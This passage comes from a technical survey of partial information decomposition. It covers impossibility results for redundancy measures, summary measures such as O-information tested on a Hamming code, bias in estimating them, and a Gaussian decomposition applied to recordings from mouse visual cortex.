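| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| each of {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| each of {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | 0 | 1 | 0.170 |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | −1 | 0.245 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

$I_{\min}$ and MMI stay non-negative because they count one bit as shared by all three sources, even though the sources are pairwise independent. $I_{sx}$ often produces negative atoms elsewhere but has none here, because it also assigns shared information to independent sources.

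### The theorem and its exact assumptions

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, used this system to prove that no redundancy function satisfies the Williams–Beer axioms, local positivity and the identity property together. Their derivation ends with the same calculation, 2 − 3 = −1. They use a broad version of the identity property that also covers groups such as {23}, and they relabel the target without listing this as an assumption.

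Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, showed that less is needed. For any fixed number of sources from three upwards, no decomposition satisfies all of these conditions:

- The atoms add up to the mutual informations, as the equations of PID require.
- No atom is negative (local positivity).
- Two independent single sources have no redundancy about a target that is a copy of them (independent identity property).
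- Renaming the outcomes of a source or of the target changes nothing (relabelling invariance).

The inequality in the monotonicity axiom is not on the list because it follows from local positivity.

Their proof compares two totals instead of working up the lattice. The three sources' individual informations add up to 3 bits, while the joint information is 2 bits. Each atom enters the first total once for every single source that can supply it, and the second total exactly once. If no atom is negative, the first total can exceed the second only if at least two single sources can supply the same positive atom. Those two sources would then have positive redundancy, which contradicts the other two conditions, since they set every pair's redundancy to zero. The same argument works with a fourth or fifth source. Rauh and colleagues had asserted the result for larger systems but proved it only for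 three sources.

Dropping any one of the last three conditions removes the contradiction. For example, $I_{\min}$ satisfies local positivity and relabelling invariance. The theorem is also about measures meant to work for every discrete system, and Matthias and colleagues leave open whether a measure restricted to continuous variables, or to some narrower class of systems, could satisfy all the conditions. Exact parity isn't essential, because if a continuous measure has a negative atom in this system, that atom stays negative when a little noise disturbs the parity.

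### A chain rule fails with only two sources

Mutual information obeys a chain rule, and the corresponding rule for redundancy is

$$I_\cap(X_1,X_2;(Y_1,Y_2))=I_\cap(X_1,X_2;Y_1)+I_\cap(X_1,X_2;Y_2|Y_1)$$

The last term is the average of the redundancies computed separately for each value of $Y_1$. Liardi et al. and Matthias et al. independently proved that this rule conflicts with the Williams–Beer axioms, even for two sources.

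The proof uses the same two coins as sources. Let $Z$ be their XOR and let the target be the pair $(X_1,Z)$. First take $X_1$ and then $Z$. The second coin provides nothing about the first, so the redundancy about $X_1$ is zero. Once $X_1$ is known, source 1 is a constant and has nothing to add about $Z$, so the second term is also zero:

$$I_\cap(X_1,X_2;(X_1,Z))=0+0=0$$

Now take $Z$ first. Neither coin alone provides anything about the parity, so the first term is again zero. But once the parity is known, each coin determines the other. Both of them then determine $X_1$, and they share 1 bit about it:

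$$I_\cap(X_1,X_2;(Z,X_1))=0+1=1$$

The two targets contain the same bits in a different order, so the redundancy would have to be both 0 and 1.

Liardi and colleagues trace the conflict to the way conditioning changes how the sources are related. Knowing $Z$ makes two independent coins copies of each other, and knowing $X_1$ makes one of them a constant. Mutual information avoids this problem because it involves only one source, or one group treated as a single source.

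This conflict is more basic than the one with three sources, because it doesn't depend on the disputed identity property. In 2018, Finn and Lizier found a version that did depend on it, and they took the conflict as evidence against that property. Matthias and colleagues show that this diagnosis can't be right, because local positivity and the chain rule together imply the identity property.

Matthias and colleagues reduce the axioms used in the proof to two requirements: a source with no information about the target shares none with other sources, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Allowing some negative atoms is therefore not enough to preserve the chain rule. $I_{sx}$ and Finn and Lizier's measure can satisfy the rule because they violate the first requirement.

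For a plain XOR gate, every decomposition without negative atoms assigns the 1 bit of information to synergy. $I_{sx}$ gives a different result. Suppose both coins show 0, so the parity is 0. The statement "the first coin shows 0 or the second does" leaves three possibilities, only one of which has parity 0. The probability of the correct answer therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the same happens for every outcome. The redundancy is −0.585 bits, each coin gets 0.585 bits of unique information, and only 0.415 bits of synergy remain. Matthias and colleagues think this has a coherent interpretation, because what the two observers both know is misleading here. Still, someone using $I_{sx}$ to look for individually informative units would have to remember that a unit can have 0.585 bits of unique information while providing none on its own.

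Under a measure that satisfies the Williams–Beer axioms, the total redundancy can therefore depend on the order in which the parts of a target are analysed. For example, analysing an object's shape and then its colour can give a different total from analysing its colour first.

### Identical atoms, different totals

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, blame the lattice rather than the choice of axioms. They start from a reasonable demand, which they call subsystem consistency. The redundancy of sources 1 and 2 should be the same whether or not source 3 is part of the analysis, so bringing in source 3 can only split it:

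$$R_{12}=I_\partial(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\})+I_\partial(\{1\}\{2\})$$

In the XOR-source-copy system, decomposing any pair of sources without the third gives each source in the pair 1 bit of unique information. Applying these results to the three-source lattice puts 3 bits into non-overlapping atoms, but the whole system has only 2 bits. Lyu and colleagues call this subsystem inconsistency.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, by the same authors, turns this argument into a lemma stating that the Williams–Beer axioms and the independent identity property are incompatible for three or more sources. Liardi and colleagues found that the proof also requires the atoms to be non-negative, an assumption the lemma doesn't state. If three atoms sum to 3 bits, the total must be at least 3 bits only if no other atom is negative, and here the negative atom at {12}{13}{23} brings the total back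 to 2. Kolchinsky's redundancy function meets every condition in the lemma, so the lemma is false as stated. With the missing assumption added, it becomes the theorem of Rauh and colleagues again.

A later result doesn't depend on that lemma. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, built two systems with three sources each. Both use nine bits in three groups of three, where the last bit of each group is the XOR of the other two:

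$$x_3=x_1\oplus x_2,\qquad x_6=x_4\oplus x_5,\qquad x_9=x_7\oplus x_8$$

Source 1 holds the first bit of each group, source 2 the second and source 3 the third. The target is $(x_1,x_5,x_9)$, one bit from each source. In the first system the groups are independent, so the target has 3 bits of entropy. The second system adds the constraint $x_9=x_1\oplus x_5$, which reduces the target's entropy to 2 bits.

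In both systems, each target bit is available either from one source or from the other two together, and neither of those two provides any of it alone. Going by this pattern, {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} get 1 bit each. The atoms have the same values in both systems, but the joint information is 3 bits in one and 2 in the other. Lyu and colleagues conclude that atoms indexed by the lattice can't determine the quantity they are supposed to decompose, whatever axioms one chooses.

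That conclusion is too strong for PID as Williams and Beer set it up. The identical atoms come from an extra rule that assigns each target bit separately to the groups that can recover it. The atoms given by Möbius inversion always add up to the joint information, so two systems with different totals can't have identical atoms. For instance, MMI assigns 2 bits to {12}{13}{23} in the first system and 1 bit in the second. With Kolchinsky's redundancy function, the atom at that node is 0 in the first and −1 in the second.

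The example shows only that recording which sources can recover each piece of the target isn't enough. The pieces may constrain one another, and a lattice decomposition can represent that relation only indirectly, through a negative atom or by treating independent sources as sharing information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* makes the related claim that, for more than three sources, no decomposition based on the lattice can be consistent for all subsets.

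### The largest compatible sets of properties

Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover to find which of 20 properties can hold together. They searched for maximal compatible sets, meaning sets to which no other property can be added without a contradiction.

| Starting point | Properties given up | Properties left |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, Williams–Beer axioms | chain rule | 19 |
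| Three or more sources, Williams–Beer axioms | chain rule, local positivity | 18 |
| Same | chain rule, strong symmetry, relabelling invariance | 17 |
| Same | chain rule, strong symmetry, both identity properties | 16 |
| No monotonicity inequality | monotonicity (weak and strong), local positivity | 17 |

Strong symmetry requires redundancy to stay the same when the target swaps places with a source. No existing measure satisfies it, so giving it up changes little in practice. Only the last row is compatible with the chain rule.

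These sets are upper limits, because the prover can rule out a combination only if someone has already proved a theorem against it. Nobody has built a measure that reaches any of the limits. BROJA comes closest for two sources, with 16 of a possible 19. Either better measures or more impossibility theorems remain to be found.

### What each way out costs

Accepting negative atoms gives up the fewest properties, but the negative values still have to be interpreted, and they don't always represent misinformation. In the XOR-source-copy system, every observation makes the true outcome more likely, so no observation is misleading. With Kolchinsky's redundancy function, the −1 only corrects for counting three linked bits as if they were separate. Liardi and colleagues report a similar view from Rauh, who describes the system as having one bit of redundant information that is not shared and so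 belongs to no particular atom.

A single atom computed from a network therefore can't be read as an amount of information that the units carry. Reporting only the positive atoms would attribute 3 bits of information about a 2-bit target to three units, so the negative atoms have to be reported alongside them. A ranking of units by one type of atom also needs to be checked against their ordinary mutual information.

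Another option is to drop relabelling invariance, as Chicharro proposes. Matthias and colleagues constructed a decomposition without this invariance. It applies $I_{\min}$ to the first component of the target, then to the second given the first, and so on, and adds up the results. No atom is negative, and the chain rule and the identity property hold.

However, this method's results depend on the order of the target's components. For the target $(X_1,Z)$ from the chain-rule proof, it finds 1 unique bit in each source, but for $(Z,X_1)$ it finds 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. In the XOR-source-copy system, sources 2 and 3 share a bit if the target lists $X_1$ first, but sources 1 and 3 share one if it lists $X_2$ first. An analyst could reverse a finding about which units are redundant by reordering the columns of a label file. Matthias and colleagues consider relabelling invariance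 the hardest property to give up, since a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Even for a target with real physical parts, a study would need to justify the order it uses.

Most people who apply MMI or $I_{\min}$ have dropped the identity property, perhaps without noticing. Matthias and colleagues defend this choice for $I_{sx}$, because independent observers can both know that some outcome did not happen. Under any of these measures, information can be redundant without being duplicated. Under MMI, all three units in the parity system share a bit, even though no single unit's activity predicts another's. To claim that units are copies of each other, a researcher also has to measure the mutual information between them.

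Kolchinsky instead gives up inclusion–exclusion, the rule that derives the size of a union from the sizes of the overlaps. If no sources overlap, the rule makes the union of the three sources

$$1+1+1-0-0-0+0=3\text{ bits}$$

which is more than the 2 bits they jointly provide. Kolchinsky took this as a reason to define the union separately. Liardi and colleagues note that 3 is only an unpleasant result, and becomes a contradiction once one also forbids negative atoms.

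Matthias and colleagues object that the parts then no longer form a decomposition. They argue that if information in source 1 is either also in source 2 or not, the redundant and unique parts should account for all of it, and parts that don't shouldn't be called redundant and unique. Researchers studying a network can still compare redundancy or synergy across layers, but they can't say that, for example, 40% of a layer's information is synergistic.

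The system information decomposition of Lyu and colleagues keeps most of the lattice but changes how the atoms add up. It applies only when there are three variables and the target consists of all three, so it decomposes their joint entropy. It keeps the ten nodes that contain at least one single source and drops the rest, including {12}{13}{23}. The atoms at {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} must be equal, and the total leaves one of them out:

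$$H(X_1,X_2,X_3)=\sum_{\text{ten atoms}}\Psi-\Psi(\{12\}\{3\})$$

In the parity system this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits with no negative atom, because under this rule the three synergistic atoms all describe the same constraint.

For the redundancy of all three variables, Lyu and colleagues use Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that each of the three determines exactly. This measure handles noise badly. Suppose three units each copy a hidden fair bit, with independent errors 10% of the time. Only a constant can be recovered exactly from every unit, so their common redundancy is zero, and each of the linked synergistic atoms is −0.229 bits. With perfect copies, the common redundancy would be 1 bit and the synergy zero. A trained network is much more likely to contain noisy copies than perfect ones, and its target is rarely just the joint state of three units, so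 the method is more useful for understanding the paradox than for analysing activations.

*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) goes further and rejects the idea that amounts of information add up like parts of a whole. It describes each term as a step from one state of knowledge to another. Redundancy is the step from knowing nothing to knowing the information both sources share about the target. Synergy is the step from combining what each source implies about the target to observing the sources jointly. No term is calculated by subtracting others, and none is negative.

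A source then has no single amount of unique information, because its contribution depends on what the observer already knows. In the AND gate, whichever coin the observer sees first contributes 0.311 bits, and the other then adds 0.5. For a network, this would give a set of contributions for each order of reading the units, rather than one number per unit. The approach also has the same weakness with noise as Gács–Körner information, because two units have no common knowledge if every combination of their values can occur, however closely their activations agree.

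## A seven-bit error-correcting code: summary measures that need no choice of definition

A decomposition with only five sources has 7,579 atoms, and the size of each atom depends on a redundancy function that researchers still dispute. Some combinations of atoms can be calculated from Shannon entropies alone, so their values are the same under every definition of redundancy. Several need so few terms that researchers can apply them to hundreds of units. These combinations lose most of the detail of a full decomposition. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) introduced two such summaries and tested them on a seven-bit error-correcting code, which is small enough for an exact calculation. Older summaries compress the dependence among many variables into a single number.

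### Interaction information

The psychologist William McGill introduced interaction information in 1954 to extend mutual information to three variables. For two sources and a target it is

$$I(X_1;Y)-I(X_1;Y|X_2)=(R+U_1)-(U_1+S)=R-S$$

The unique information of source 1 cancels, so the result is the same under every definition. For the AND gate it is −0.189 bits.

Subtracting in the order above makes redundancy positive and synergy negative, which matches the convention for O-information below. Williams and Beer subtract in the opposite order, so synergy is positive. The order matters only when the total number of variables, including the target, is odd.

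For more variables, interaction information adds and subtracts the entropies of all the non-empty subsets $A$:

$$-\sum_{A}(-1)^{|A|}H(X_A)$$

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information*, point out that this measure behaves oddly. For a set of fair bits in which the last is the XOR of all the others, its value is −1 with three bits, +1 with four and −1 again with five, while a set of identical bits always scores +1. The number of entropies needed to compute it also doubles with each extra variable.

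### Total correlation, dual total correlation and O-information

The next three measures treat all variables alike and need no target. Total correlation (TC), from 1960, is the amount by which the separate entropies exceed the joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\sum_{i}H(X_i)-H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Dual total correlation (DTC), from 1978, starts from the joint entropy and removes the part that is private to each variable:

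$$\mathrm{DTC}=H(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\sum_{i}H(X_i|X_{-i})$$

Here $X_{-i}$ means all the variables except $X_i$, so $H(X_i|X_{-i})$ is the uncertainty about one variable that remains when all the others are known. With two variables, TC and DTC both equal the mutual information. With more they can differ, and Rosas and colleagues named the difference O-information:

$$\Omega=\mathrm{TC}-\mathrm{DTC}$$

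They reason that a redundant system needs many constraints to keep its variables equal but has little randomness to share, so its TC is larger than its DTC. A synergistic system has few constraints and a lot of shared randomness, so its DTC is larger. Positive O-information therefore means that redundancy dominates, and negative O-information means that synergy dominates.

Three copies of a fair bit have individual entropies that add up to 3 bits and a joint entropy of 1 bit, so TC is 2 bits. Any copy determines the others, so no copy holds private information and DTC equals the joint entropy of 1 bit. The O-information, TC minus DTC, is +1 bit. In a parity triple, where the third bit is the XOR of two independent fair bits, the joint entropy is 2 bits, so TC is 1 bit, DTC is 2 bits and the O-information is −1 bit.

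If three variables each hold two bits, one from a set of copies and one from an unrelated parity triple, their O-information is zero. O-information adds up over independent parts, and the positive value from the copies cancels the negative value from the parity triple.

| System | TC | DTC | $\Omega$ | TC + DTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| Parity triple | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
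| Each variable holds one part of both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Two copies and an unrelated bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So an O-information of zero can mean strong redundancy and strong synergy in equal amounts, purely pairwise dependence, or no dependence at all. The sum of TC and DTC, sometimes called S-information, helps to separate these cases. It adds up the information that each variable shares with all the others. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) treat the sum as the strength of the dependence and O-information as its balance, and describe the two as largely independent axes. But the sum includes pairwise dependence, so a weak mixture of redundancy and synergy could have the same values on both measures as a copied pair. Analysing smaller groups of variables can reveal that one group is redundant and another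 synergistic. It doesn't help with the mixed triple above, because the O-information of any two variables is zero.

Unlike interaction information, O-information can be interpreted the same way as variables are added. For $n$ binary variables, it ranges from $-(n-2)$ to $n-2$. Rosas and colleagues prove that only an $n$-bit parity system reaches the minimum and only $n$ copies of the same bit reach the maximum. Values near these limits constrain even pairs of variables, while values nearer zero constrain only larger groups. With ten binary variables, for example, an O-information above 7 means that every pair must be correlated, and an O-information of −7.5 means that no pair can share more than half a bit of information.

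### Counting the sources that information depends on

O-information can be high in a layer whose units carry no information about the target. Three identical units that are independent of an image's label have an O-information of +1, whether or not the analysis includes the label. The two averages from Gutknecht and colleagues distinguish the sources from the target.

The summary measures are based on two counts for each atom. The degree of redundancy, $r$, is the number of single sources that can each supply the atom's information. The degree of vulnerability, $v$, is the number of single sources whose loss would make that information unavailable. The atom {1}{2}{34} has $r=2$, since source 1 or source 2 is enough, and $v=0$, since no source appears in all three groups. The atom {12}{13} has $r=0$, since no source is enough alone, and $v=1$, since only source 1 appears in both groups.

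Averaging these counts over all atoms, weighted by their size, gives the average degree of redundancy $\bar r$ and the average degree of vulnerability $\bar v$. Neither requires the atoms themselves:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

The proof counts atoms in the same way as Matthias and colleagues' argument about the XOR-source-copy system. Summing the information that each source provides individually counts each atom $r$ times. Likewise, $I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})$ is the sum of all atoms that disappear without source $i$, so the second numerator counts each atom $v$ times. Each source's term in that numerator is also a lower bound on the damage from ablating that source.

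| Three binary sources | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|
| All copy the target | 3 | 0 |
| Target is their parity | 0 | 3 |
| Only the first matters | 1 | 1 |

The XOR-source-copy system is a good check that the choice of definition makes no difference. Each source provides 1 bit of a 2-bit target, and any two sources determine the third, so $\bar r=3/2$ and $\bar v=0$. MMI gives one atom of 1 bit that each of the three sources can supply alone ($r=3$) and another that none can ($r=0$), so the average is 3/2. Kolchinsky's redundancy function gives three atoms of 1 bit with $r=1$ and one of −1 bit with $r=0$, which also average to 3/2, as do the atoms of $I_{sx}$.

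The averages can be computed without choosing a definition, but their interpretation depends on that choice. If no atom is negative, $\bar r>1$ implies that at least two single sources can supply some of the same information. Kolchinsky's atoms for this system contain no such redundancy, but $\bar r$ still exceeds 1 because one atom is negative.

### The code as noise rises

A Hamming (7,4) code protects four message bits with three check bits. The message occupies positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit is the parity of three message bits:

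$$C_1=C_3\oplus C_5\oplus C_7,\quad C_2=C_3\oplus C_6\oplus C_7,\quad C_4=C_5\oplus C_6\oplus C_7$$

The receiver recomputes these parities. If one bit has flipped, the positions of the failed checks add up to its position. For example, an error in bit 3 makes checks 1 and 2 fail.

Gutknecht and colleagues send random messages through a channel that flips each bit independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The seven received bits are the sources, and the original bit 3 is the target. Their formulas give the following values.

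| $\varepsilon$ | Information from received bit 3 | From all seven bits | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Without noise, the receiver can read the target directly from bit 3. No other bit alone gives any information about the target, because checks 1 and 2 each mix bit 3 with two unknown message bits and the remaining positions don't involve it. So $\bar r=1$. The receiver can also reconstruct the target from any of four groups of three bits, such as bits 1, 5 and 7. In any decomposition without negative atoms, the whole bit of information therefore belongs to the atom {3}{157}{267}{146}{245}. The receiver can lose any one position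 and still recover the target, so $\bar v=0$.

At every noise level, bit 3 is the only bit that is informative alone, so $\bar r$ is its share of the joint information. A little noise makes bit 3 unreliable, but the checks can correct many of the errors, so the joint information falls more slowly than the information in bit 3, and $\bar r$ drops.

$\bar r$ turns upward again near $\varepsilon=0.12$ because the correction loses accuracy faster than the bit it corrects. A reconstruction from three received bits is wrong whenever an odd number of them have flipped. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, bit 3 is right 95% of the time and the reconstruction is right 86% of the time. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, bit 3 is right 70% of the time and the reconstruction 53%, which is hardly better than a guess. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, almost all of the little information that remains comes from bit 3, and $\bar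 r$ returns to 1.

Vulnerability first rises because noise makes every bit useful as a check on the others. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, losing bit 3 removes 0.055 bits of information, and losing any other bit removes 0.017. $\bar v$ is the sum of the seven losses, each taken as a share of the joint information, and it exceeds 1 once $\varepsilon$ is a little above 0.1. When $\bar v$ exceeds 1 and no atom is negative, some of the information depends on at least two particular bits.

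The peak of $\bar v$ is about 1.21, near $\varepsilon=0.22$. Beyond it, the other six bits contribute less and less. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, bit 3 contributes 0.70 to $\bar v$ and the other six together contribute 0.50, but at $\varepsilon=0.3$ these contributions are 0.91 and 0.21. In the limit only bit 3 matters and $\bar v$ is 1, the same as in the system where one source has all the information.

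Between roughly 0.12 and 0.22, both averages rise. A typical piece of information becomes easier to get from a single bit, but losing single bits also becomes more damaging. Redundancy and vulnerability are therefore not opposites.

### The redundancy–synergy index and its dual

Neuroscientists have long used the redundancy–synergy index (RSI) of Chechik and colleagues, which subtracts the joint information from the sum of the individual ones. It follows directly from $\bar r$:

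$$\mathrm{RSI}=\sum_i I(X_i;Y)-I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)=(\bar r-1)\,I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)$$

For two sources, this is $R-S$. For more than two, it can weight redundancy more heavily than synergy, because an atom that $k$ single sources can each supply has weight $k-1$, while an atom that no single source can supply has weight −1. For example, three sources that copy a 1-bit target score +2, but three sources whose parity is the target score only −1.

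Gutknecht and colleagues define a dual index, $(1-\bar v)$ times the joint information, which is lopsided in the opposite direction and gives the same two systems +1 and −2. For the Hamming code at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two indices differ in sign. RSI is −0.18 bits because much of the information requires several received bits, and the dual index is +0.36 bits because much of it remains when any single received bit is lost.

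With two sources, each index determines the other. Redundant information has $r=2$ and $v=0$, unique information has $r=1$ and $v=1$, and synergistic information has $r=0$ and $v=2$, so the two counts always add up to 2 and $\bar v=2-\bar r$. This relation no longer holds with three sources. For example, a secret that any two of three people can reconstruct has $r=0$ and $v=0$. It is synergistic because no single source reveals it, but it is also robust because it survives the loss of any one source. Error-correcting codes are designed to store information in this way.

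### What each summary requires and what it hides

In the table below, $n$ is the number of sources if the measure has a target, and the number of all variables otherwise. The last column lists pairs of different systems that the measure cannot distinguish.

| Measure | Target | Terms | Same value for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction information | optional | $2^n-1$ entropies | four copies and a four-bit parity system |
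| TC | none | $n+1$ entropies | a parity triple, and a copied pair with an unrelated bit |
| DTC | none | $n+1$ entropies | three copies, and a copied pair with an unrelated bit |
| O-information | none | $2n+1$ entropies | independent bits and the mixed triple |
| $\bar r$ | one | $n+1$ mutual informations | the parity of two sources and of three |
| $\bar v$ | one | $n+1$ mutual informations | copies and the two-out-of-three secret |

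For a layer of a thousand units, O-information takes 2,001 entropies, while interaction information takes more than $10^{300}$.

The averages can also hide opposite structures in one system. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a system with four sources and a 2-bit target. One target bit is the parity of sources 1 and 2, which are independent, and the other is an unrelated bit that sources 3 and 4 both copy. Both averages equal 1, as they would if one source held all the information about the target. Analysing the pairs separately gives $\bar r=0$ and $\bar v=2$ for sources 1 and 2, and the reverse for sources 3 and 4. Researchers need a reason to choose those pairs, because checking every subset would lose the advantage of having few terms.

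High values of $\bar r$ are harder to interpret in large systems. If no atom is negative, the share of information that at least two single sources can each supply is at least $(\bar r-1)/(n-1)$. When $\bar r=2$, this lower bound is half for three sources but only 0.1% for a thousand, since a tiny amount of information carried by every source could produce the same average. Low values are easier to interpret because the share that no single source can supply is at least $1-\bar r$ for any number of sources. For the Hamming code at $\varepsilon=0.1$, that share is at least a quarter.

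### Biases in estimating O-information

Even a measure with few terms can be hard to estimate. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated three independent variables with 50 possible values each. The true O-information is zero, but the average estimate from 10,000 samples was −3.11 bits, more than halfway to the minimum of −5.64. The variables have 125,000 possible combinations, so their true joint entropy is 16.9 bits, but the observed entropy of 10,000 samples can't exceed 13.3 bits. For three variables, joint entropy enters O-information with a plus sign, so underestimating it biases the result toward synergy.

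The direction of the bias depends on the system. In a perfectly synergistic triple, each pair has the same joint entropy as all three variables, and finite samples underestimate all of these entropies equally. The measure subtracts the three pair entropies and adds the triple's entropy once, so the estimate moves towards redundancy. A small sample can therefore make independent variables look synergistic and can also understate real synergy.

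Gehlen and colleagues derived a correction from the number of combinations that occur in the data, but it removes only part of the error. They applied it to health data from 1,684 people, sorting each variable into ten bins. Simulated independent triples of the same size averaged −0.377 bits before correction and −0.142 after, so they recommend using such simulations as a baseline. Of the 20 most synergistic triples in the real data, 90% contained a ratio, such as the share of one fat among all the fats in a blood particle. Ratios are synergistic by construction, so these results reflected the definitions of the variables rather than biology.

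Fitting a simple model instead of counting combinations can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, toward redundancy. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated data with dependencies among three or more variables, then fitted models that contain only pairwise interactions, including Gaussian ones. The fitted models had higher O-information and lower S-information than the original data, which suggests that they had lost synergy, even though they reproduced the means and covariances to within about 1% on average. Models in which each variable depends directly on at most one other cannot have negative O-information, so using one rules out a synergy-dominated result in advance.

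They also found that negative values are typical of large random systems. If every probability distribution over $n$ bits is equally likely, the average O-information falls by about 0.28 bits with each additional bit once $n$ is large. Among random sets of eight Gaussian variables, fewer than one in a thousand had positive O-information. Nobody yet knows whether brains and trained networks resemble such random systems, so a negative O-information in a large network is weak evidence that learning or evolution has favoured synergy.

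The two degrees have their own sampling problem because both divide by the joint information. In three datasets in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, the uncorrected joint information was about 30–50% too high. If the individual informations were accurate, this error would make $\bar r$ about a quarter to a third too low.

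## Recordings from mouse visual cortex: estimating the parts from continuous activity

Counting how often each combination of values occurs works for a few coins or binned measurements, but not for populations of neurons, whose joint activity almost never repeats exactly. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used a Gaussian model instead and applied it to recordings from mouse visual cortex.

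Researchers at the Allen Institute recorded from more than 80 mice with Neuropixels probes, thin devices that pick up many neurons at once. The mice watched natural images flash on a screen for 250 ms at a time. The same image appeared several times in a row before a new one replaced it, and a mouse received water if it licked when the image changed.

Venkatesh and colleagues took activity in the primary visual cortex as the target and activity in two higher visual areas, VISl and VISal, as the sources. Redundant information is then the information about primary visual cortex activity that either higher area provides on its own. For each area, they counted spikes in 50 ms windows after the flash and kept the top ten principal components, which are the weighted combinations of neurons' spike counts that vary most across trials. Each trial therefore gives thirty numbers per window.

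### A Gaussian version of BROJA

The model treats each source as a noisy linear readout of the target:

$$X_1=H_1Y+N_1,\qquad X_2=H_2Y+N_2$$

The matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$ contain gains, and the Gaussian noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ may be correlated with each other. Invertible linear rescaling leaves information unchanged, so the target and each noise term can have unit variance in every direction. The joint information is then

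$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\left(\mathbf 1+H^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}H\right),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf 1&C\\C^{\mathsf T}&\mathbf 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the identity matrix, $H$ stacks the two gain matrices, and $C$ contains the covariances between the two areas' noise.

BROJA varies only the relation between the sources, which in this model means varying $C$. The algorithm searches for the $C$ that minimizes the joint information. Venkatesh and colleagues call this minimum the union information, $I_\cup=R+U_1+U_2$. Synergy is the real joint information minus $I_\cup$, and redundancy is $I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I_\cup$.

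For example, suppose a one-dimensional target reaches both areas with gain 1 and independent noise. Each area provides 0.5 bits, and both together provide 0.792 bits. As the noise correlation is raised towards 1, the areas become copies of each other and the joint information falls to its minimum of 0.5 bits. There are therefore 0.5 bits of redundancy, 0.292 bits of synergy and no unique information.

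For larger matrices, the algorithm uses gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting $C$ to lower the joint information. If the result is no longer a valid covariance matrix, the algorithm sets the negative eigenvalues to zero and rescales. With ten components per area, $C$ has 100 entries to adjust, whereas a search over discrete distributions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 20 components per area, one decomposition took about 0.64 seconds.

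Venkatesh and colleagues' search covers only Gaussian distributions, so they could guarantee only a bound on the BROJA values. They conjectured that the bound was exact for Gaussian data, and Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*. Among all distributions with the same means and covariances, the Gaussian leaves the most uncertainty about the target once the sources are known, so replacing any candidate with its Gaussian counterpart never raises the joint information. Zhao and colleagues also wrote a version of the algorithm that runs more than ten times faster when both sources have over 100 dimensions.

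### Tests with known answers

For Gaussian variables with a one-dimensional target, BROJA and MMI agree, so the right answer is easy to calculate. BROJA values also add across independent systems, so one-dimensional systems can be combined into larger test systems.

In one such test, the target consists of two independent signals. Source 1 receives the first with gain 3 and the second with gain 1, and source 2 receives them with the gains swapped. Decomposing the information about each signal separately and adding the results gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1.16 unique bits in each source and 0.14 bits of synergy. MMI applied to the whole system gives 2.16 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 1.30 bits of synergy, because it compares only the total information in each source, and the totals are equal. The agreement between measures on Gaussian data therefore disappears once the target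 has two dimensions, and the target in the mouse analysis has ten.

The algorithm recovered the additive answer. Venkatesh and colleagues then joined independent copies of the system until each variable had 128 dimensions, and the relative error stayed below $10^{-6}$. These tests used the true covariance matrix, so they check the optimisation but not estimation from data. In a further test on simulated spike counts, which were Poisson rather than Gaussian, the method came close to the exact discrete BROJA values. The simulation used two one-dimensional sources and a million samples.

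### Bias from small samples

A covariance matrix estimated from few trials makes variables look more closely related than they are. With $n$ trials, the estimated entropy of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian variable is off by about

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log_2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The formula in the paper omits a factor of one half, which is needed because Gaussian entropy is half the logarithm of a determinant. The bias in mutual information follows from the biases in the entropies, since mutual information is calculated by adding and subtracting them.

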